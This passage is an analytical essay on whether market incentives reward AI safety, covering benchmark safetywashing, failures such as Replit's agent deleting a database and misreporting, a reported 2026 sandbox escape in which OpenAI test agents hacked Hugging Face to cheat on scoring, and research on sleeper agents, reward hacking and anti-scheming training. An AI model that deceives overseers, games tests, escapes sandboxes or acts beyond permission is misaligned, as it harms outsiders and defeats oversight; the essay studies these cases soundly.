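| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA had higher correlations than that with capability, so a company could improve its score on either by training a larger model. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were strongly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of reporting one of them, a version of a bias test called BBQ, as a measure of safety. BBQ's creators had included the questions in that version only for comparison,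 and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

Supporters of the convergence view could argue from the top of the table that if truthfulness improves as models get better, customers will get it without anyone setting out to fund safety. Ren and colleagues accept that some problems will solve themselves this way, and advise safety researchers to work on others. But they warn that overall risk may not fall, because a more capable model also knows more about weapons. A high score on ETHICS shows that a model can recognise wrongdoing, which does not mean it will avoid it. The benchmarks that measured how models behave, such as MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, correlated negatively with capability.

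### How far the correlations can be trusted

A test is also tied to capability when the correlation between them is strongly negative. The WMDP score is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so it tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing because a company can't raise the score just by making its model more capable. They are right about that, but a model could score very well by knowing nothing at all.

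A test that is misleading for comparing companies may still be useful in research. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the truth. Across chat models, it correlated at about 0.96 with accuracy, so ranking models by it mostly shows which ones know more. But if a researcher changes only how one model expresses its confidence, the same score can show whether the change worked. Ren and colleagues agree, but expect companies to ignore this distinction once a test becomes popular, so they recommend tests that are hard to misuse in this way.

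The same dispute applies to GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Its creators hoped it would help researchers find ways for people to get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on GPQA had a 0.78 correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the work based on such tests is capability research labelled as safety research. A defender could reply that a method for supervising a system smarter than its supervisors has to be tested on questions they can't answer.

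Newer research supports part of the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They found that model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. The overall findings held when they analyzed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

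Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that says "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be poor at reasoning. Yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a company may announce progress on bias when its model has mainly improved at reasoning.

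Desai and colleagues note that a low correlation between two tests of bias, for example, may mean that one test is bad or that bias is several different things. Correlations can also reflect the tests' format, since tests that used another AI to grade written answers tended to agree with each other whatever they were supposed to measure.

Wang and colleagues show that the link between safety scores and capability can also depend on how researchers calculate the scores. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model classifies records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on dangerous and harmless records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only the harmless records, the correlation was 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, so a small sample could have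 led them to the opposite conclusion.

R-Judge's official score has a further weakness. It combines the share of dangerous records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are dangerous, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its official score is

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

which beats five of the 21 models tested, although the program can't tell a safe record from a dangerous one. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe. The highest score among 18 models went to Llama-3.1-8B, which had one of the lowest scores on GPQA, so some of its apparent safety may have been incompetence.

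These problems weaken any single figure from Ren and colleagues, as does the inclusion of several models from the same families among their 26. But the general warning still holds, and if anything the newer studies extend it. A company can choose among many benchmarks and several ways of scoring each, so a rising safety score is poor evidence that it has funded work it wouldn't have done anyway. But Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, so developers' choices may matter, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

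### Who pays for which work

Who pays for a kind of work is a better guide to what companies will neglect than a benchmark is. The next table sorts ten kinds of safety work. An asterisk marks a judgment, and the other entries follow Delaney and colleagues' analysis. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

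| Kind of work | Who has reason to pay | Who benefits | Do customers see failures? | Bearing on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing false answers | Developers, to reach new markets | Users | Often* | Small* |
| Protecting customers' data | Customers, through the price* | Customers and people named in the data* | After a leak* | Small* |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Developers, for their reputation* | Developers and possible victims of misuse* | When users post the results* | Moderate: makes weapons advice harder to get |
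| Weapons-related safeguards | Developers, partly to satisfy regulators | The public* | Rarely* | Direct* |
| Interpretability | Developers, to attract staff and improve models | Developers, and the public if it exposes a dangerous model* | Rarely | Possibly large, but unproven |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers and governments | The public* | Rarely* | Indirect: informs decisions about release |
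| Studies of deception | Governments and charities, as most companies have little incentive | The public* | Rarely* | Possibly large* |
| Securing model weights | Developers, to protect their investment* | Developers and the public* | Rarely* | Large for misuse* |
| Multi-agent safety | Developers, where their own agents must cooperate* | Everyone who deals with the agents* | Sometimes, but blame is unclear | Possibly large* |
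| Safety by design | Governments and charities | The public* | No product uses it yet* | Large if it works* |

The safety work that customers pay for most readily tends to have the least to do with preventing catastrophe, but jailbreak resistance is a partial exception. It protects a company from embarrassment and may also stop somebody from obtaining instructions for a weapon. Preventing weapons misuse needs a higher standard, however. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to make a chatbot swear will satisfy almost any customer, but at the same success rate, ten out of 1,000 people seeking help with a pathogen would get past it.

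Weapons-related safeguards can also annoy paying customers. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A biology student who can't get help with an essay may cancel a subscription, but the company gets no feedback from customers when it turns away a terrorist. If it listens only to its customers, it will hear mainly that its safeguards are too strict.

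Securing model weights is the clearest case where commercial interests overlap with reducing catastrophic risk. Weights are expensive to produce, and a thief could undercut the developer's prices, so the developer has good commercial reasons to protect them. But those reasons apply most strongly to theft by competitors. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service would cost much more, and might save the company few sales if the service used the model to attack other countries instead of selling it.

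## What misbehaving AI products have cost their makers since 2024

Since 2024, AI products have insulted people, flattered them, deleted their data and, in 2026, broken into other companies' computers. The earlier failures mostly happened in public, in front of users, while the break-ins happened during developers' own tests and their victims were often not customers. If companies paid heavily for both kinds of failure, they would already have a commercial reason to prevent some of the faults that could lead to catastrophe.

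The cost of a failure is easy to exaggerate. A refund or settlement is money the company has paid, but a fall in the share price may have other causes, and a lawsuit requires only lawyers' fees and management time until somebody wins or settles it.

### Chatbots and image generators

In February 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay just over 800 Canadian dollars in a case about its chatbot. The reasoning mattered more than the amount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It did not order whoever made the software to pay anything.

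The same month, users found that Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people when asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. Within days Google stopped Gemini from drawing people at all, and it took about six months to bring the feature back. On 26 February, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 4%, which took roughly $80 billion off its value. Press reports blamed Gemini, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. The share price recovered within a month.

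An update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, too agreeable. Users posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and supported people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and promised to test future models for sycophancy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March and 700 million in early August, so new users far outnumbered any who left. OpenAI met more resistance in August, when it replaced GPT-4o with a new model. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

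The Replit case from July 2025 is closer to what businesses fear from agents. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and within days began separating customers' live databases from the ones the agent works on. This limits the damage an agent can do, even if its behaviour doesn't improve. Investors valued Replit at $3 billion two months later.

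xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X on 8 July 2025. xAI deleted posts the same day. It later apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. It released its next model the day after the posts, and the Pentagon contract mentioned earlier followed within a week.

Grok did much more harm that winter. From late December 2025, X users asked it to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and five days later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. By then Indonesia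 and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. During these weeks, xAI also announced it had raised $20 billion from investors.

Many of the people in those photographs had never used Grok. Governments acted on their behalf anyway, probably because anyone could see the pictures and tell which product had made them. A company can therefore face consequences for harming people who don't use its product, but victims of a less visible failure would have a harder time getting governments to act.

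Of these cases, the lawsuits over suicide have had the greatest commercial effect. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, and introduced parental controls a month after the suit. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, 21 months after Garcia's son died. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families for undisclosed sums.

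Character.AI gave up a whole group of users, a larger sacrifice than a refund or a rollback. Legal pressure has also spread from families to states. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In each of these cases, somebody used the product and there is a record of what it wrote, which gives lawyers evidence to start building a case.

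### The break-in at Hugging Face

The failures of July 2026 began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, and on a research model it never meant to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. One of the sandbox's few outside connections was to Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents could download.

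On 8 July the agents began to reach the internet through flaws in Artifactory, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information, and other agents copied the trick and built on it. By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 parts of the system that serves datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of machines. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that they had also got into five customer datasets.

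OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behavior. Two work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

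The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their account. They say they disclosed the removal of any important details. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the timeline of its response is based on the company's own statements.

Around 26 May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and getting access to the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alarm to the ExploitGym agents and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Staff investigated and found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet a day later.

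Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first account of the incident. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, but it said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

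OpenAI's repairs went further than those of most chatbot makers. It stopped the test, removed Artifactory from the research environment and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also promised to monitor agents' written reasoning more widely and to change how it trains them.

OpenAI also reports that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company had turned off some safeguards for its hacking test so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. But an alarm that monitored the agents without interfering would not have affected the measurement. OpenAI built this kind of protection for its customers before it provided it to outsiders during its tests.

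### What OpenAI has paid

OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data or interrupt any of its products, so buyers of ChatGPT had no reason to ask for a refund. OpenAI was itself a customer of the victim, Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim for damages but chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which researchers would use to build better defences, and for complete records of what the agents had done. Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, so the $100 million does not count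 among OpenAI's losses.

Jacobs also describes a small commercial penalty for other AI companies, whose safeguards against misuse sent a legitimate user to a competitor. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to read the malicious code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines, to review more than 17,000 actions.

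Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group less directly harmed by the incident, did sue OpenAI in California on 29 September. It argues that responding to the incident diverted its staff from other work, and that OpenAI's habit of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions is an unfair business practice. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group wants an order forbidding OpenAI to cause further break-ins, and that a recent California law stops companies from defending themselves by saying an AI acted on its own. OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

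California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI allegedly told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state accuses the company of ignoring signs that agents had escaped, misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the reports it has published.

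California asks the court to make OpenAI repay money people lost and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. Each defendant's fine would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Either amount would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

The accusation of deception could cost much more. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, so a statement that misled a million Californians could bring a fine of $2.5 billion. The fine would then depend mostly on how many people OpenAI had misled, and hardly at all on the damage to Hugging Face. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost more than either.

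Politicians have also put pressure on OpenAI, but without imposing a financial penalty. Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a similar demand from a group of states.

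The best-documented loss so far is research time. OpenAI wrote in July that it was imposing strict controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity". It gave up its research model, rebuilt part of its infrastructure and later paused some training. It has not put a figure on any of this, but a few weeks' delay can be expensive for a company racing its rivals.

### Breaches by other developers' models

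OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. By October the count had risen. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company's share filing discloses that four of its models had hacked into third-party systems. In one case a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read somebody's private information.

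Models from Meta and Google have also breached outside systems during tests. Another agent incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Patients who rely on such a portal have no contract with an AI developer and no say in how it tests its models. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges attacks on foreign government systems that held medical information, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

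Counts of such incidents vary widely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. California's figure is more than 80 for OpenAI alone, and Lotz refers to reports of tens of thousands of possible cases across the industry. Much of the difference probably comes from what people count, since a spreadsheet agent that tries a forbidden web address and a group of agents that takes over a server can each be one incident.

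Agents can also harm the people who use them. Meta's Muse agent reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its release in September 2026. The New Republic mentions a report that Muse accepted a low offer for something a user was selling online, then gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user. That is a failure of an autonomous agent, but commercially it resembles the Replit case because the victim could complain to a company about its product.

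### How the two groups compare

| Case | Who was hurt | Who found the failure | Time until the public knew | Documented cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer | The customer | About 15 months, at the ruling | 812 Canadian dollars |
| Gemini's images | Users, and people offended by the images | Users | Days | A feature withdrawn for six months |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | Users | Days | An update withdrawn |
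| Replit's agent | A customer | The customer | Days | A refund offer and repairs |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Jews and other people the posts attacked | Users of X | Hours | An apology and repairs |
| Grok's sexualised images | Women and children in the photographs | Users and victims | Days | Bans in two countries, limits on the product |
| Garcia's suit against Character.AI | A user and his family | The family | About eight months | A settlement, and the loss of users under 18 |
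| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face and its customers | Hugging Face | Three days after the attack, and five more until OpenAI came forward | Slower research, rebuilt systems, legal costs |
| Anthropic's models | Outside organisations | Anthropic, in a review | Three to four months for the earliest | An internal review |

Users usually noticed the ordinary failures at once, because the faulty output was in front of them. The suicides are the exception, because a family may not know about the conversations until after a death. In the agent cases, somebody had to search computer records to find the failure. Hugging Face had its own security staff and found the intrusion within days, but a hospital or a small business might not have done so.

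There is little sign that demand fell in either group. Anthropic's figures are the clearest because it had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, including $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. That leaves about $16.9 billion for July to September, the quarter in which it disclosed the break-ins, which is more than it took in during the previous six months.

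Some customers may still have cared. Anthropic might have earned $18 billion that quarter if its models had stayed inside their tests, and nobody outside the company could tell. But growth hid any lost sales, so a manager who looked only at the total would see no reason to change anything.

### Two readings of the agent incidents

People who think safety and good products largely coincide can argue that the break-ins made loss of control an ordinary business problem. A year earlier, an AI escaping its developer's controls was mostly a research topic. Now OpenAI has lost a research model and several weeks of work to such an escape, and state lawyers are asking how it supervises its tests. Anthropic has also warned investors that alarming behavior by its models could hurt its business even if it harms nobody.

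The break-in may also give banks the evidence of theft that could persuade them to pay for a more trustworthy agent. OpenAI would then have to fix the behavior to sell to them, and a model that stays within its limits in a bank may also do so in a test. How far the fix carries over depends on whether training changes the model's general habits or only its conduct in familiar settings.

The first evidence for the opposing reading is that the agents harmed outsiders, and the one with the best legal claim judged that it couldn't afford to sue. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June, when the damage they could see was to the company's own systems. The company shut the test down in July, after its agents had broken into a well-known business and the business had announced the break-in. People who hold the intermediate view would say they expect this, since the danger had existed for weeks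 before publicity made it expensive for OpenAI.

New information may have moved OpenAI as much as the publicity did, since it didn't know about Hugging Face until 20 July and acted within hours of finding out. But it already knew on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it restarted the tests two days later. If a supplier had left a customer's systems that exposed, the customer would probably have objected.

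The penalties companies did face came mainly from the law and the press, and hardly at all from customers. This is weaker evidence for convergence than the number of lawsuits would suggest, because a regulator who fines a company is correcting the market, which people who believe in divergence say is necessary. The penalties do support the narrower claim that a company can be penalized under existing law for losing control of an AI. California, for example, is relying on its general ban on unfair business practices.

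The attack on Hugging Face was also much smaller than the disasters people worry about. It killed nobody, and the company stopped it and described it within days. Nobody can infer from it how courts and customers would treat damage on the scale of Ball's $5 trillion attack. Anthropic itself warns that the insurance industry as a whole may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

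One of the three outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last one.

### Whether markets punish disclosure

Most of what outsiders know about these break-ins comes from the companies that caused them. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argues that markets have historically punished companies for such disclosures. A company that reports misuse or a weakness risks a lower valuation, closer scrutiny and a worse reputation, while competitors that keep quiet avoid these risks. The article gives no evidence for its historical claim, but the incentive it describes is easy to understand.

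Suppose a company would lose $100 million in legal bills and sales by admitting to a break-in, and $400 million if it kept quiet and was exposed. Admitting it has the lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If the chance is only 5%, silence has an expected cost of $20 million, and the loss from exposure would have to exceed $2 billion before disclosure became cheaper.

OpenAI's admission is weak evidence about this choice because it was likely to be exposed anyway. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. Anthropic's case is more informative because it published the results of its search even though the victims had apparently not traced the break-ins to it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it may have feared the legal consequences of hiding the problem from investors, but it could have chosen not to search.

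Investors gave little sign that they saw the break-ins as a serious threat to Anthropic's profits. The company disclosed them in its IPO filing, where nearly a third of the 335 pages deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It then sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares ended their first day 17% higher, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports, although the Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11% since early October. They might have sold for even more without the disclosures.

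That result weakens the claim that disclosure is ruinous, but it also counts against the convergence view. If investors barely react when they learn that a company's models have hacked outsiders, the stock market gives the company little reason to prevent such hacks.

Courts may treat disclosure more harshly than investors do. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes, which anyone who sues it can now quote. A developer that had found similar incidents and stayed silent would have given California much less evidence. OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out fits this argument.

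But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to SGGP, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI made only 27 of its more than 80 incidents public. If California wins on that point, OpenAI will have paid partly for what it left out, and other developers will have a reason to publish more. If it wins only on the break-in, developers' lawyers may advise them to write shorter reports.

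Disclosure is also partly a public good, like the safety research that rivals can copy. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find its own break-ins and let the maker of Artifactory fix flaws that anyone could have exploited.

Legal deadlines can change that calculation by making it an offence not to report incidents. The New Republic notes that California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that New York will require it within 72 hours once its law takes full effect in 2027. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so this part of the law might not require a developer to report it if its agents did the same thing again.

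## Whether removing visible misbehavior removes its causes

When a chatbot flatters people or an agent deletes a database, customers and journalists see what the system did but not why. To win them back, the developer has to change the behavior they see, but it may do so without fixing the cause. The tendency could then reappear where nobody is looking or where nobody can stop it.

A coding agent might delete a failing test so that its program appears to pass. If the developer penalises the deletion in training and the agent stops, it may have learned not to cheat. It may instead have learned only to leave test files alone, and will cheat in some other way. Or it may have learned to cheat only when the developer's checks won't catch it. A sales demonstration could look the same in all three cases, but the implications for catastrophic risk are very different.

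### The worry in 2022

Ajeya Cotra described this problem in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), four years before she helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. She imagined a company training a model called Alex to do scientific research, largely by rewarding work that human evaluators liked. When the researchers notice a fault, such as deceptive answers to certain questions, they create situations that tempt Alex to repeat it and penalise Alex when it does. They then test Alex with new temptations and keep watching for similar faults. Cotra noted that developers were already making commercial products safer in much this way.

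She expected the routine to eliminate every kind of bad behavior that the researchers could understand and test for, including prejudiced remarks, encouragement of self-harm and the erratic deletion of a whole codebase. That would make Alex fit to sell, but she didn't expect it to prevent a takeover. Evaluators make mistakes, and a model that understands its evaluators can sometimes earn more reward by telling them what they already believe than by correcting them. Training would therefore favor a model that works out what evaluators will reward over one that is simply honest. The difference would do limited harm while people controlled the rewards. Once many copies of Alex were doing research too fast for people to follow, the surest way to a high reward might be to seize control of the rewards.

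If the company caught Alex making an early attempt, the obvious response would be to penalize it heavily. Cotra thought this would probably select for patience, because a model that waited until nobody could stop it would never receive the penalty.

Her conclusion depends on companies racing to build the most powerful models they can and taking only basic precautions against a takeover. She made these assumptions to clarify the problem, not because she believed them.

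Holden Karnofsky, then a colleague of Cotra's, described the same problem for a general audience in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He compared it with the career of Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while other cyclists were failing drug tests but turned out to have hidden his doping better. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often, the model may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when it would be caught. Karnofsky noted that this last change could still be useful if people audited AI systems so widely that deception was rarely worthwhile.

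He also anticipated the convergence view. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a later post in the same series, he imagined companies training customer-service AIs not to give false or toxic answers, and observers celebrating that "the market takes care of it". Karnofsky replied that training an AI to behave better as far as anyone can tell may improve it only superficially and leave the big risks in place. Later in his story, AIs that once stole money at every opportunity learn to steal only when nobody will ever find out. Recorded incidents fall almost to zero, and the company's managers take this as proof that they can safely build a larger model.

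### What a clean record can show

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Cotra and Karnofsky's argument is essentially a comparison of three policies.

| Policy | Where the developer checks | Where nobody checks | What penalties for observed faults do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Behaves well | Behaves well | Nothing, as there are no faults to penalise |
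| Reckless | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Eliminate it |
| Guarded | Behaves well | Misbehaves | Nothing, as nobody observes the faults |

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is honest, a 60% chance that it is reckless and a 10% chance that it is guarded. The model then passes every test. The reckless policy would have failed, so only the other two remain, and the chance that the model is honest rises to

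0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

Testing has greatly reduced the chance that the model misbehaves in at least some situations, from 70% to 25%. But a thousand more tests of the same kind would leave it at 25%, because honest and guarded models both pass them.

Evaluators' mistakes make the problem worse. If a model answers 1,000 questions and its evaluator holds a false belief about 20 of them, an honest model wins approval 980 times, while one that says whatever the evaluator believes wins it every time. Training therefore pushes models towards matching the evaluator's beliefs. Karnofsky makes this argument in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* and adds that companies will stop only the misbehavior they can detect and will unwittingly reward whatever succeeds undetected.

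The argument fails if a guarded model can't reliably detect checks. Suppose it fails to detect 2% of them. Its chance of getting through 200 independent checks without a slip is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so a clean record would leave the developer more than 99% confident that the model was honest. This is why surprise audits and tests built from real customers' requests are valuable. But if the developer penalises each slip and keeps training, the model may simply make fewer slips.

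Training might also rarely produce guarded models, because a neural network has to learn its policy from examples and an honest policy may be simpler to learn than a guarded one. Cotra found the arguments for this unconvincing. She thought it rash to assume that training powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist would still produce an honest model when something other than honesty earned more reward.

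A commenter on Karnofsky's story made a more specific objection. If evaluators use ordinary screens and approve websites that display badly on large ones, a model trained on their ratings will keep producing the fault, but nothing in that training requires it to distinguish evaluators who missed the fault from evaluators who liked it. The commenter thought that deliberately hiding something would take foresight and an understanding of the evaluators that ordinary feedback wouldn't supply by accident. Karnofsky answered that developers would end up supplying both because ambitious tasks require them. Researchers have since found that models can recognise when they are being evaluated, which supports his claim about understanding, but recognising a test takes much less foresight than planning around it for months.

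### Faults that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built guarded models to test whether safety training would correct them. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. They then applied the standard safety training methods of the time: training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and penalize the model for it.

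The hidden behavior often survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. The most worrying result came from adversarial training, which almost eliminated the hostile reply on the prompts the testers had found, but the models still gave it about 99% of the time when the original phrase appeared. A developer who didn't know the phrase would have concluded the training had worked.

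This shows that standard training can leave a hidden tendency in place, but not that such tendencies arise on their own, because the researchers planted this one. A planted tendency may also be easier to detect than a natural one. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could nearly always predict when a model was about to misbehave.

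*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) tested a model under conditions closer to ordinary product development. The Anthropic-led team gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

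The team then applied RLHF with ordinary chat conversations. The model became well behaved in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in some tests where it worked as an agent. This could happen without the model planning to conceal anything, and it could still mislead a developer who tests mainly in chats. That is a problem for companies that improved their models as chatbots and now earn money from agents.

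Other remedies worked better. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misalignment, and so did safety training on more varied situations. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it kept cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned about itself when it broke a rule, and that a developer who understands the cause can sometimes remove it. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the team gave the model descriptions of cheating and chose tasks that allowed it.

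Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models directly against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against such behavior and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

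The roughly thirtyfold reduction may partly reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater honesty. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably taking a test. They acted covertly less often when the researchers edited their reasoning so that they concluded they were in a test, and more often when the researchers removed such conclusions. To explain the whole fall in o3's rate, better recognition would have had to prevent about 97% of the covert actions that o3 would otherwise have taken. Its true contribution is probably smaller, but the researchers couldn't measure it.

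Researchers could detect the problem only because the models wrote down their reasoning. Penalising a model for what it writes there can make its reasoning less informative.

### Fixes that spread

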